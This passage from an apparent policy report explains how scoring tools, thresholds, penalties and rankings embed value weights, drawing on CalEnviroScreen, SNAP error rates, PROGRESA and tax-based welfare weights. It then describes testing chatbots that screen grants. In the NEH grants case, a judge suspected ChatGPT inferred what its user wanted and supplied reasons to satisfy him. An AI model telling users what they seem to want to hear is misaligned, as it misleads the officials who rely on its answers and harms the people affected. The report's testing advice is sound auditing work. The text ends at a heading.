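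An indicator that the designers leave out has a weight of zero. CalEnviroScreen leaves out indoor air quality because San Francisco has data on it but the state as a whole does not, Benjamin Huynh told CalMatters (2026). The measure chosen for an indicator also affects which tracts qualify. CalEnviroScreen measures asthma by emergency room visits, which undercounts groups who use emergency rooms less. When Huynh and colleagues used survey data on chronic lung disease instead, more tracts with large foreign-born populations qualified.

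Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either, because indicators that rise and fall together reinforce each other. Huynh and colleagues tested how well each indicator alone could predict which tracts would qualify, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Education scored 0.91 and pesticide use 0.52. Pesticide use formally has the same weight as any other exposure, but it is almost no help in predicting whether a tract will get priority.

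Using percentiles adds another weight. For a typical indicator, the gap between the 60th and 80th percentiles is 0.6 standard deviations, while the gap between the 80th and 99th is 2.6. The tool treats these gaps as nearly equal, so a given increase counts between four and five times as much in the middle of the range as near the top. August and colleagues defend percentiles because the data may not support exact comparisons of size, and because they want to find places with many burdens rather than a few extreme ones. That aim is reasonable, but it disadvantages a tract with one very severe problem.

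Multiplying the two scores makes pollution count for more where people are more vulnerable. An extra point of pollution adds 8.78 points to Parlier's score, but only 4 to the score of a tract with a population score of 4. August and colleagues cite a study in which the link between fine particles and heart disease was 50% stronger for women in poorer neighbourhoods. This supports some extra weight, though not necessarily more than double. They also note that some people may be ten times more sensitive than others to certain chemicals, which would support a larger difference. The formula uses one of a wide range of weights that the evidence could justify.

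### What equally defensible versions would change

Huynh and colleagues varied three of these choices by replacing percentiles with standard scores, replacing multiplication with averaging, and adding health indicators. Across the combinations, 16.1% of all tracts, or about 1,300, could gain or lose their designation, and the tool designates only 25% of tracts. A tract at the cut-off could move by 44 percentile ranks, while one at the 95th percentile could move by 18. This makes the tool much more reliable for the worst-off places than for those near the cut-off.

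Huynh and colleagues compared tracts just above the cut-off with tracts just below it and estimated that designation raised funding by 104% (95% confidence interval 62% to 145%). That comes to $2.08 billion over four years for 2,007 tracts, or about $1 million each. Another 400 tracts would have qualified only under an alternative version, which would have brought them $632 million. The funding estimates use version 3.0. The totals are less certain than the effect at the cut-off because they assume that the same effect holds for tracts far above it.

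The alternative version would designate more tracts with many people of colour in poverty, but fewer tracts with large populations of colour overall. The researchers also searched for settings that would favour a political party, and could raise the number of designated tracts in one party's districts by up to 39% or cut it by up to 34%. They did not claim that anyone had done this. But officials who can see who gains from each defensible version before choosing one could favour a party without breaking any rule.

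The 16.1% figure may not hold for version 5.0, which has newer data, new tract boundaries and two more indicators. But the formula is the same, and August and colleagues acknowledge that the tool is sensitive to how it combines data and which indicators it uses. According to CalMatters, six tracts in San Francisco's Chinatown and Tenderloin qualified under the draft of version 5.0 but not the final version. OEHHA describes the data corrections behind such changes as very minor.

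Averages can also hide people who still need help. In San Francisco's Hunters Point, one tract's population has doubled since version 4.0. OEHHA thinks its vulnerability score probably fell because wealthier people moved into new housing. The longer-term residents may be no better off, but the tract now has a weaker claim to help.

One remedy is to accept tracts that qualify under any of several versions. Huynh and colleagues calculated that also accepting tracts designated under the previous version reduces the sensitivity by 40.7%, and that adding their alternative version brings the reduction to 71%. California has done something similar. OEHHA's *SB 535 Disadvantaged Communities* lists 2,259 tracts that qualified on their overall score in 2026, 9 on pollution alone, and 436 because they overlap with areas designated in 2022. The last two groups add about 20% more tracts, so each tract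 gets less of the reserved money on average unless the total grows.

### Where it draws the line

Many systems estimate the probability that a person is in need and recommend support when it exceeds a threshold. That threshold implies a judgment about how much worse it is to miss someone in need than to support someone who isn't.

Let p be the probability that an applicant is in need, M the harm of missing a person in need, and W the harm of a wasted award. Refusing support has an expected harm of pM, and giving it has an expected harm of (1 − p)W. The system should recommend support when pM is larger. At the threshold t the two are equal:

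tM = (1 − t)W, so M/W = (1 − t)/t

At t = 0.2, missing a person in need counts 4 times as much as a wasted award. At 0.5, a common default in software, the two mistakes count equally. At 0.8, a wasted award counts 4 times as much as missing a person in need. A programmer who keeps the default of 0.5 has therefore made a policy decision, perhaps without noticing.

The same threshold can imply different weights for different groups. Suppose the scores understate one group's need, so that a score of 0.2 means a true probability of 0.3. The ratio for that group is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Out of 100 people in that group at the threshold, 30 are in need rather than 20. A missed person in that group therefore counts only 58% as much as one in the other group.

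The best repair is to correct the scores. If the builder can't do that, a lower threshold for the affected group would restore the ratio of 4. If the scores understate that group's need by a third throughout, its threshold should be about 0.13. Separate thresholds may be unlawful for some traits, so the agency needs legal advice before using them.

The formula only works if the scores are probabilities. CalEnviroScreen produces ranks, and its cut-off acts as a cap, so a quarter of tracts qualify on their overall score whether pollution across the state doubles or halves. Budgets can have a similar effect. If a fund can afford 500 awards and the 500th applicant has a 0.6 probability of need, the implied ratio is 0.67. That ratio treats waste as worse than missing someone, but nobody at the agency has to believe this, because the ratio came from the legislature's budget.

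For systems that flag people for investigation, the formula compares a missed fraud with a false accusation. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, citing the news site Proof News, that Michigan's MiDAS system wrongly accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud in its first two years. The state later reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings, and 93% involved no fraud. If a system with accurate scores flags everyone above a threshold and only 7% of those flagged committed fraud, the threshold must be below 0.07. Such a threshold gives a missed fraud more than 13 times the weight of a false accusation.

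### Penalties from outside

A builder can get all of this right and still work for an agency that has reason to care more about one kind of mistake than another. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps roughly 36 million Americans buy food, will soon be an example. States run the programme, and the federal government has always paid for the benefits. Under a recent law, most states with a payment error rate of at least 6% will eventually have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of that cost, depending on the rate.

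The national error rate was 10.62% in 2025, and 35 states could face a charge based on their 2025 rates. Several of them are buying AI to find errors. Blake reports that Nevada spent about $1 million on software that gives cases a risk score, West Virginia spent nearly $900,000 on the same product, and Florida approved $4 million for machine learning. Michigan's tool, which checks cases before approval, reviewed 17,500 in three months and found $150,000 in potential errors, or less than $9 per case. Michigan has not disclosed how often the tool flags a case wrongly.

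How these tools affect families depends partly on what the official rate counts. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, explains that the rate covers benefits paid in the wrong amount, including those paid to households that should not have qualified. It leaves out eligible households that a state wrongly turned away or cut off. APHSA's *10 Things to Know About the SNAP PER* (2026), from an association of state human services agencies, adds that the rate doesn't measure delays or fraud.

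| What the state does | Counts in the payment error rate? |
|---|---|
| Pays a household too much or too little | Yes |
| Accepts a household that doesn't qualify | Yes |
| Pays the right amount but makes certain procedural errors | Yes, for the whole benefit |
| Wrongly refuses an eligible household | No |
| Wrongly suspends or ends a household's benefit | No |
| Decides too late | No |

The third row dates from 2022, according to *SNAP Includes Extensive Payment Accuracy System* by CBPP, a think tank that studies programmes for low-income people. A procedural mistake can make a correct $300 payment count as a $300 error, while a wrongful refusal of $300 is not counted at all.

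A state could lower its error rate by refusing people who qualify. Suppose it pays $2 billion a year in benefits with an error rate of 8.5%, or $170 million. Households with irregular wages receive $200 million of the benefits, and $50 million of that is paid in error because their incomes are hard to track. If the state drove away all of these households, each of which could have been eligible for some benefit, it would pay $1.8 billion with $120 million in errors, a rate of 6.7%. The state's share of the cost would fall from 10% to 5%, and its bill from $200 million to $90 million.

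No state has announced such a plan, and Nevada says its software has not led to wrongful denials or delays. But the incentive exists, and software can have the same effect without anyone intending it. A model trained to predict payment errors would rate households with irregular wages as risky. Caseworkers would then ask those households for more documents, and some eligible people would give up.

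The government measures wrongful refusals separately, in a case and procedural error rate. *Visualizing SNAP Performance Indicators*, an online dashboard of official data, puts it at 44.5% for 2023. According to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service, which oversees the programme, the rate also counts procedural faults such as a notice without the required wording, so it doesn't mean that 44.5% of refusals were wrong. States already review a sample of denied and terminated cases every month, so they have data to test whether a new tool increases wrongful refusals. States should require vendors to run that test before the states pay for the software.

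### Questions for the builder

An agency can put these questions to a vendor or to its own staff. Good answers will include numbers for each affected group.

1. What exactly does the system predict or maximise, and how does that differ from what the policy is meant to achieve?
2. What second measure of need can we compare the scores with? Are people from different groups equally in need at the same score?
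3. When and how did someone collect the training data? Who is missing from it, and what does the system do when a record is blank?
4. Does the system compare people, households or areas? If it adjusts for household size, which method does it use, and who would gain from another?
5. How much does each indicator count once you allow for the number of indicators in its group? Which ones move together, and which did you leave out because you had no data?
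6. What other versions could you defend? How many people would gain or lose support under each, and how much money would move?
7. Did you choose the final version before or after you saw who would benefit?
8. What is the threshold, and what does (1 − t)/t come to for each group? Who approved that ratio?
9. If a budget or quota sets the cut-off instead, how different are the people just above it from those just below?
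10. Which penalties or targets does the agency face, and which mistakes do they ignore? Have you tested the system on people whom the agency refused?

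## Estimating the weights from what the system recommends

An auditor can measure the combined effect of a system's hidden design choices on a group by comparing what the system recommends with how much each person stands to gain. An agency that has found many of these choices may still not know whether they favour the group overall, because some will help the group and others will hurt it.

### A limit from two decisions

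Suppose a fund awards grants of equal cost to people in groups A and B. The last person it funds in group A gains 6, on whatever scale the auditor uses for benefit. An unfunded person in group B would gain 9. If the system ranks people by weighted gain, then

6 × (weight of A) ≥ 9 × (weight of B), so (weight of B) / (weight of A) ≤ 6/9

The system gives group B at most two thirds of the weight it gives group A. Other decisions can supply a lower limit. If the fund supports someone in B who gains 12 and refuses someone in A who would gain 5, then B's weight is at least 5/12 of A's, which puts it between 0.42 and 0.67 of A's.

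If helping the unfunded person in B costs 1.5 times as much, the gain per grant-sized sum falls from 9 to 6. The upper limit then rises to 1, so the refusal is not evidence of unequal weights.

An auditor should also compare people within each group. If the fund supports someone in A who gains 4 and refuses someone else in A who would gain 7 at the same cost, no weight on group A can explain the choice. The auditor may have measured the gains badly, or the system may have responded to some other trait or made a mistake. Real data will contain many such cases, and the limits that different pairs place on the weights will contradict each other, so the auditor will need a method that uses the whole ranking and allows for error.

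### Finding the weights that best explain a ranking

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, set out such a method. They first estimate how much each household would gain from a programme, and then look for the weights that best explain the order in which the programme ranked the households. In their model, the value of helping household i is

ΔSᵢ = w(xᵢ) × (b₁Δvᵢ₁ + b₂Δvᵢ₂ + … + a)

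Here Δvᵢ₁ is the household's gain on one outcome, such as consumption, and b₁ is the value of that outcome under the policy. Further terms cover other outcomes, such as health. The constant a is the value of giving the help regardless of its effects. The welfare weight w depends on xᵢ, the traits the policy might favour, such as low income.

The method then treats the ranking as a series of choices. The programme picks one household from the full list, then another from those that remain, until nobody is left. Each choice depends on ΔS plus a random error, which covers both mistakes in the ranking and mistakes in the estimated gains. With the usual assumption about how such errors are distributed, the probability that household i comes next is

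exp(ΔSᵢ) / the sum of exp(ΔS) over household i and every household ranked below it

Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole ranking. Take three households with values of 2, 1 and 0. The probability that the first comes top is 0.67, and the probability that the second then beats the third is 0.73, so the order 2, 1, 0 has a probability of 0.49. The reverse order has a probability of 0.02. A computer tries different values of w, b and a until it finds those that make the actual ranking most probable.

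An auditor can estimate the weights from a system's recommendations only if some traits affect how much a household gains but not the weight it receives. If every trait could affect both, differences in weight alone could explain any ranking, and the auditor could not tell from the data whether gains mattered at all. The auditor therefore needs to compare households that there is no reason to weight differently but that gain different amounts. If those that gain more tend to rank higher, the auditor can estimate how strongly the ranking depends on gains. Any priority a group has beyond what its gains explain must then come from its weight.

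Björkegren and colleagues excluded detailed household composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34, from the weights. These details help predict how much a family gains from a cash payment, but officials are unlikely to value a child's welfare differently because of the mix of men and women at home. Choosing which traits to exclude is a judgement that an auditor cannot confirm from the ranking, so the auditor should try several sets and report whether the weights change.

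### The test on Mexico's PROGRESA

PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997, paid poor families an average of about $20 a month if they kept up doctor's visits and school attendance. Within poor villages, it ranked households by a poverty score based on traits such as family structure, language, occupation and housing materials.

The programme suits this method because Mexico introduced it in stages. Of the 506 villages in the evaluation, the administrators randomly chose 320 to start in 1998, and the other 186 waited until 2000. Comparing the two groups in late 1999 shows that, on average, the payments raised consumption per person by about 16% and reduced sick days among young children, but had little effect on missed school days.

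Björkegren and colleagues analysed the ranking of 7,767 households that had both a child under six and one aged 6 to 16. They estimated the weights twice, first assuming that every household gained the same amount and then using the estimated gains. They also estimated the weights behind a revised score that Mexico adopted in 2003, and surveyed 429 Mexican residents in 2023 about which households should get priority. The table converts their logarithmic estimates into multipliers, so a value of 1 means that a trait makes no difference.

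| Trait | 1999 score, if all gain equally | 1999 score, allowing for gains | 2003 score, allowing for gains | Residents in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous household | 1.83 | 0.84 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| Twice the income | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| One more household member | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| Head finished middle school | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.94 |

Indigenous households gained much more from the payments than other households, especially in consumption. After allowing for this, the ranking implies a weight for them about 0.84 times that of otherwise similar households (an estimate of −0.174 on the logarithmic scale, 95% confidence interval −0.225 to −0.042). The ranking alone appears to favour them strongly, with an estimate of 0.606, or a multiplier of 1.83, but a programme that weighted everyone equally would have ranked them higher still, with an estimate of 1.987.

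The estimated η for income is 0.19, which is not directly comparable with the Treasury's 1.3. The researchers recorded consumption gains in logarithms, so an extra peso already counted for more in a poor household, and the 0.19 measures the additional priority given to poorer households.

Residents favoured the same kinds of households as the 1999 score did on income, household size and education. Björkegren and colleagues describe the two sets of weights as similar, but the education weights differ considerably in size. The score roughly halved a household's weight if its head had finished middle school, whereas residents would have reduced it by only 6%. Residents also slightly favoured indigenous households.

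The method can also estimate the weight a policy gives each outcome, but these estimates are harder to interpret when families choose the outcome themselves. For example, a family decides how much of a payment to spend and how much to save. If officials trusted that decision, they would value the extra money regardless of how the family used it, and the estimated weight on consumption would be zero. For PROGRESA it was well above zero, so the programme seems to have given consumption more weight than the families did. The researchers suggest in *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (VoxDev, 2026) that the designers may have worried about parents spending too little on their children.

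Health and schooling together accounted for less than 1% of the programme's implied value, although its policy documents emphasised both. For anything a family can influence, the estimate only detects disagreement between the officials and the family, so the low figure doesn't show that officials thought health and schooling worthless. The estimates for these two outcomes were also imprecise.

Changing the weights would have affected who got the money much more than average outcomes. With residents' preferences, indigenous households would have had far higher priority, but average consumption would have risen by only about 1.4%, and the average young child would have had 0.634 sick days a month instead of 0.645. An evaluation that tracked only average outcomes could easily miss a large change in the weights.

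### How certain the indigenous weight is

The researchers have become more cautious about this result. The abstract of their 2022 draft, *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, said that indigenous households "were in fact assigned a lower welfare weight", and the draft put the difference at 11.7%. The 2025 abstract says only that the programme "did not actually assign them a higher welfare weight", even though the main estimate is now further below zero. In VoxDev, the researchers write that there is "some evidence" that the programme slightly disfavoured these households.

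A still earlier draft, *(Machine) Learning what Policymakers Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2021), reached the opposite result. It estimated a higher weight for indigenous households, at 0.116 with a standard error of 0.099. These households were found to gain less from the programme, so their high rank suggested that the programme favoured them. The analysis covered 13,438 households, including many without young children. It also used a different statistical method and a different formula for the weights, and measured consumption in pesos rather than logarithms.

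The unit used to measure gains can change which family appears to benefit more. Suppose a payment raises one family's consumption from 100 pesos per person to 120, and another's from 250 to 280. The second family gains more in pesos, but the first gains more in percentage terms, 20% against 12%. If the programme ranks the first family higher, an auditor who counts pesos will conclude that it favours that family, while one who counts percentages may see no favour.

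The 2025 paper contains similar reversals. The weight on indigenous households turned positive when the researchers measured consumption in pesos, and also when they used only the yes-or-no decision on eligibility instead of the full ranking. In both cases it was still much smaller, relative to the other weights, than the ranking alone would suggest. There is therefore good evidence that larger gains explain much of the priority for indigenous households, but only weak evidence that the programme valued these households less than others. The 95% interval doesn't reflect this doubt, because it accounts for sampling error but not the choice of units or model.

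### Where the inference can fail

If a policy favours an ethnic group and the auditor leaves ethnicity out, the effect will show up in the weight on a related trait, such as income or district. Björkegren and colleagues therefore advise including both the traits that ought to matter and those that raise concerns about bias. But adding a trait that nearly always occurs with another makes both estimates imprecise, because the method cannot separate their effects.

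Some traits are never recorded in a database. Suppose officials give priority to families they judge to be needy, and those families also spend most of any payment on food. An auditor who cannot observe need might conclude that the officials value food spending, when they actually value helping needy people, regardless of what those people buy.

Mistaken beliefs about gains are another problem. PROGRESA's designers built their score to predict which households were poor, before the trial had measured anyone's gains, so they could not have deliberately marked down indigenous households for gaining more. The weight of 0.84 describes what the score did, given the gains measured later. That may be enough for an agency deciding whether to revise a score, but a court deciding whether officials intended to discriminate would need other evidence.

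The method also treats any outcome that the auditor hasn't measured as unaffected or worthless. When the researchers left out consumption, the weights were close to those from the ranking alone, so an auditor whose survey had not asked about consumption would have concluded that PROGRESA strongly favoured indigenous households. A later study found that some recipients invested part of their payments, and the main analysis doesn't count this investment. If non-indigenous families invested more, the analysis understated their gains and its estimate of the indigenous weight was too low.

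Help can also spread to other people. PROGRESA families shared money with neighbours who received nothing from the programme, and the trial could estimate only the average size of this effect. Having only an average matters little if every family shares about the same amount, but if poorer families share more, counting only their own gains understates the value of helping them.

Small samples limit which weights an auditor can estimate. The researchers had 6,784 households from which to estimate gains, but could not tell whether the programme valued a reduction in sick days. They also had to assume that it valued each outcome equally for every household. A fund with 300 applicants a year could not realistically estimate separate weights for ethnicity, disability and region. In the researchers' simulations, once the sample for estimating gains was large enough, adding more ranked households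 made the weights much more precise. Before paying for a trial, an agency can run such a simulation to check whether the trial will be large enough to answer the agency's questions.

### Weights inferred from taxes

Economists have used an older version of this reasoning on tax systems. They assume that a government has already set taxes as well as it can by its own values. *A Simulation Method to Calculate Inverse-Optimum Social Marginal Welfare Weights* (Isaak and Jessen, 2023) explains that the cost of giving a euro to a group must then equal the group's weighted benefit. Otherwise the government could do better by moving money between groups.

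The cost of a tax cut differs from its face value because people respond to it. Suppose cutting low earners' taxes by €100 costs the government €120, because some people then work less and pay less tax. Suppose also that cutting high earners' taxes by €100 costs €80, because some of them work more. A government that is content with its tax system must then value a euro for low earners 1.5 times as much as a euro for high earners.

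Hendren (2020), in *Measuring Economic Efficiency Using Inverse-Optimum Weights*, estimates that a dollar of benefit to the poor in the United States should count roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much as a dollar to the rich, because making taxes less progressive could turn a dollar for the poor into $1.50 to $2 for the rich. If a ratio of 2 applied to the two flood schemes, the $3 million saved for poorer households would count as $6 million, and the scheme that saves richer households $10 million would win, although it loses heavily at η = 1.4. Hendren's weights are based on whether the tax system could deliver the same help at lower cost, so an agency that relies on them needs some reason to expect that the tax system will deliver it.

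Isaak and Jessen (2026), in *Measuring Redistributive Preferences Implicit in Tax Policy*, apply the method to Germany and find that a euro for the poorest tenth of households counts about three times as much as a euro at the median. Couples on low to middle incomes have much higher weights than single people. This is because couples are taxed jointly on their income, so a tax cut aimed at those couples leads some people in better-off couples, particularly second earners, to work less. That makes the cut expensive, and under this method a more expensive cut implies a higher weight on the couples it is meant for. Perhaps German politicians do favour couples, but they may never have known about the cost.

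How much people respond to taxes is disputed, and it can determine the answer. For the highest earners, the standard formula simplifies to

g = 1 − a × e × τ / (1 − τ)

where g is the weight on their last dollar relative to a dollar of public money, τ is the top tax rate, and e measures how strongly their reported income responds to tax. The constant a, about 1.5 in the United States, describes how incomes are spread at the top. With a rate of 42.5% and an e of 0.25, g is 0.72. With an e of 0.9, g is zero. The same tax rate therefore fits a government that values rich people's spending quite highly, and one that gives it no value but expects high taxes to raise little money.

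Lockwood and Weinzierl (2016), in *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, found that American taxes on high earners between 1987 and 2010 were much lower than would be optimal under economists' usual assumptions. They suggested that the public may care more about high earners than economists assume, that people may overestimate how much taxes discourage earning, or that the political process may fail to reflect what the public wants. Surveys show that most Americans want high earners to pay more, which supports the last explanation, but Lockwood and Weinzierl found that the answers may depend on what information respondents receive. They concluded that the existing data could not settle the question.

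An auditor who finds a strange weight in an advisory system has three possible explanations to consider. The agency may really hold that value, it may have been wrong about who benefits, or a vendor or a budget rule may have produced the weight without anyone choosing it. The estimate cannot distinguish between them, so the auditor has to read the design documents and interview the people involved.

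One check from the tax method is also useful for spending programmes. Bergstrom and Dodds (2026), in *A general theory of inverse welfare functions*, show that a negative weight signals an inefficient tax schedule, which the government could change to make some people better off and nobody worse off. They also find that realistic complications, such as property taxes or the effect of taxes on wages, can change the weights substantially. In a spending programme, the nearest equivalent to a negative weight is a fund refusing one person while supporting another in the same group who would gain less. If that happens often, the agency should first improve the ranking within each group, which it can do without deciding how to weigh one group against another.

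### What an auditor needs, with or without a trial

Tax weights depend on a single trait, income, and a single outcome, money after tax. Auditing an advisory system usually takes more data.

| What the auditor needs | Possible source | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| The full ranking or scores | The system's logs, or a new run on past applicants | Yes-or-no decisions will do, but the weights are less precise |
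| Applicants' traits, including those that should not count | Application forms, surveys | The effect of a missing trait shows up in a related one |
| How much different applicants gain | A pilot with random assignment | The auditor must assume gains or calculate limits |
| The outcomes the policy is meant to improve | Follow-up surveys, health and school records | Priority for big gainers can look like favouritism |
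| The cost of helping each applicant | Budget records | Groups that cost more to help can look undervalued |
| Officials' final decisions | Case files | The auditor cannot separate the software's weights from the officials' |

Data on how much people gain are usually the hardest to get. An agency that can't help everyone at once can choose at random who gets help first, as Mexico did with PROGRESA. Some people have to wait, but that is true of any phased introduction. The pilot needs to include some people whom the system would reject. Otherwise the auditor has to guess their gains from those of the people it accepts, as PROGRESA's researchers had to do for the 14% of households that were ineligible.

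If a system is already in use, an auditor can compare people just above the threshold with people just below it, as Huynh and colleagues did with California's census tracts. This shows what the help achieved for people near the threshold, who may differ from the neediest applicants. The auditor can also borrow estimates from a similar programme elsewhere. This takes little work, but a cash payment, for example, may do more in a village with a clinic than in one without.

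An auditor who has only rough estimates can still calculate the limit from two decisions, as a range. Suppose the last clinic that a fund supports in a town would prevent between 6 and 8 hospital admissions, and a village clinic that it refuses would prevent between 7 and 12. The upper limit on the village's weight is then between 6/12 and 8/7, or 0.5 and 1.14. Because that range includes 1, the auditor can't conclude that the system undervalues villages. The auditor can, however, report that the system undervalues them if the village clinic would prevent more admissions than the town clinic.

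An auditor can also fix part of the model and estimate the rest. The values of different outcomes might come from medical research, which leaves only the welfare weights to estimate. Or the auditor could assume equal welfare weights and work out how the agency would have to value each outcome to justify its ranking. If the agency would have to value a missed school day more than a month in hospital, the assumption of equal weights is probably wrong. Neither approach requires traits that affect only the gains, though both still need an estimate of those gains. Björkegren and colleagues tried several such assumptions on PROGRESA. The weights on income, household size and education kept their direction, but the indigenous weight turned positive because the assumed values gave consumption much less importance. An auditor using this method should publish the weights under several assumptions.

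The method needs only a proposed ranking, so an agency can use it before a system affects anyone. This is easier with software because an auditor can run the software on thousands of past or invented applicants at almost no cost. Inferring weights from a chatbot's answers takes a different kind of test. Checking an update might show an agency how the weights have changed. In the PROGRESA comparison, the 2003 score raised the weight on indigenous households but cut the extra priority for lower incomes by more than 60%, from an η of 0.19 to 0.07.

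People outside government can do the same analysis. VoxDev gives the example of a local charity that audits a proposed vaccine allocation and takes the results to a public hearing. The charity could do this without the agency's permission, but it would need the proposed ranking, the traits behind it and some evidence of who benefits.

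## Testing language models that give spending advice

An auditor can read a scoring formula to see how much weight it gives a poor household or a rural clinic, but can't do the same with a large language model like the one behind ChatGPT, because none of the model's billions of numbers is that weight. The model writes its answer a word or so at a time, and each word depends on all the text before it, so naming a group can help one application and hurt another.

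A language model's answers also vary more than those of a formula such as CalEnviroScreen, which always gives the same score to a census tract with the same data. The model usually picks among likely words partly at random, so the same question can get a yes one time and a no the next. Rewording the question can also change the answer, as can a new version of the model, which the supplier may introduce halfway through a round of grants.

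An agency therefore has to test a specific version of a language model together with the prompt, meaning the instructions and question that officials give the model. It can't test a model once and approve it for every use. One careless prompt played a large part in a recent American court case.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In early April 2025, the US government ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds scholars, museums and other organisations. Judge McMahon, in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), described three separate screenings that came before the terminations, and only one of the three used AI.

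| Screen | Who ran it | Method | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff ratings | NEH employees | Judged grants made since January 2021 against new presidential orders | Low, medium, high or not applicable |
| Keyword search | Justin Fox | Searched descriptions for terms such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay" | Lists titled "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants" |
| ChatGPT | Justin Fox | Asked one question about each short description | Yes or no, with a brief reason |

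The presidential orders required agencies to end funding for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". Fox worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit in the president's executive office. Neither Fox nor Nate Cavanaugh, who worked on the grants with him, had previous experience in government or in awarding grants.

Fox used ChatGPT to find more grants to cancel among those that NEH's staff had rated "not applicable". He pasted in each description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to begin with yes or no and give a reason in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

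ChatGPT answered yes for an edition of ancient Roman laws, saying it would contribute to the understanding of Roman history and law. It also answered yes for the repair of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and for the preservation of old Boston Pops concert broadcasts. A whaling museum had described its planned exhibition as "inclusive", and ChatGPT cited that as a link to DEI.

The prompt made such answers likely. The words "at all" set a very low threshold, and most humanities projects have some connection to culture or identity. A yes-or-no answer also doesn't distinguish a slight connection from a project's main purpose. Because ChatGPT had to give its verdict first, the explanation that followed may have been just a justification for it.

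McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what Fox was looking for and supplied reasons to satisfy him. That is plausible, but the ruling cites no test of it, and ChatGPT answered no for some projects. A tester could check by also asking ChatGPT whether each project is unrelated to DEI. If it often answered yes to both questions about the same project, it would be agreeing with whatever the question suggested.

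Fox's question also did not cover how good a project was or how many people it would reach. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep. A yes therefore ruled out keeping a grant whatever its benefits, which in effect gave the people it served a weight of zero.

Fox sent Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, lists that combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings. McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written many of the reasons in them. He asked DOGE to spare projects whose stated reason showed no DEI component, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused.

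The government ended 1,057 grants because it had marked them as related to DEI. The final lists also drew on staff ratings, so these losses can't all be attributed to ChatGPT alone. Grants that ChatGPT classified as unrelated to DEI had little protection either. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 of those awarded under the Biden administration. ChatGPT may therefore have changed the official reason for a cancellation more often than whether a grant survived. An auditor could test this by rebuilding the lists without ChatGPT's answers.

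### What the court decided

On 7 May 2026, McMahon ruled the terminations unlawful. They violated the First Amendment because the government had singled out projects for the views they seemed to express and for their association with the Biden administration. They also violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection because officials had cancelled grants on the basis of race, religion, sex and other protected traits. DOGE had no legal authority to decide which NEH grants to end.

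The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon rejected this: "There is no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT." DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers. Neither Fox nor the government could name a grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reasoning. McMahon wrote that when a government uses an AI system's classifications in its official actions, they are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

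The ruling does not forbid agencies from using a chatbot to review grants. Fox's keyword search involved no AI, and McMahon counted it as part of the same equal protection violation. She also held that the accuracy of a DEI label made no difference. A better model with a clear definition of DEI would have made fewer absurd mistakes, but the terminations would still have been unlawful. An agency therefore needs to establish that a criterion is lawful before it tests how well a chatbot applies it.

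McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices but did not require it to pay the money immediately. NEH has begun to restore the grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026). The government appealed on 6 July, and the case was still open in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. A higher court could still overturn the ruling. The American Council of Learned Societies, an association of scholarly societies that brought one of the two lawsuits, has a separate appeal over NEH's closed offices and programmes (ACLS, 2026).

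### A test for a chatbot that screens or ranks

One comparison in the ruling comes close to a test. ChatGPT answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, and no for a programme in which veterans and other West Texans would read war literature. McMahon concluded that the veterans' ethnicity made the difference. ChatGPT's stated reason, which mentioned recognising Chinese American veterans, supports this. But the projects also differed in other ways. A tester could isolate the effect of ethnicity by changing only the words "Chinese American" in the first description and asking again.

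A full test repeats that step across many cases:

1. Record the exact version of the language model, the prompt, the settings and any documents the chatbot can consult. The results apply only to that combination.
2. Assemble a fixed set of cases, mostly real past applications with personal details removed. Add some invented ones to cover groups that rarely apply.
3. Change one trait at a time, such as ethnicity, disability or region, and leave everything else alone. Try several ways of signalling the trait, because a surname may have a different effect from an explicit label.
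4. If the chatbot compares options, show each pair in both orders.
5. Ask each question many times.
6. Repeat the test with several reasonable wordings of the prompt.
7. Fit a choice model, which estimates how much each trait contributed to the chatbot's choices.

If a chatbot only answers yes or no, the tester can count the answers that change. Suppose that adding "Chinese American" to 200 descriptions turns 60 answers from no to yes and 4 from yes to no. The share of yes answers rises by 28 percentage points. Some answers would change by chance, so the tester should also ask about the original descriptions twice. If only 5 answers flip in each direction between those two runs, chance can't explain the rise.

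Ten runs are too few to detect a modest preference. If a chatbot picks one option 60% of the time, the 95% margin of error is about 30 percentage points after 10 runs and 10 points after 100. But a tester learns little about other applications from 100 runs on one. If the tester used 200 cases with two labels, two orders and five wordings, and ran each combination 10 times, there would be 40,000 answers, but the margin of error would have to reflect that they came from only 200 cases.

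Some chatbots have a setting that makes them give the most likely answer every time. This makes the advice easier to reproduce, but it can turn a slight preference into a consistent one. A chatbot that would otherwise favour one group in 51% of close cases might then favour it in all of them.

### Turning choices into households

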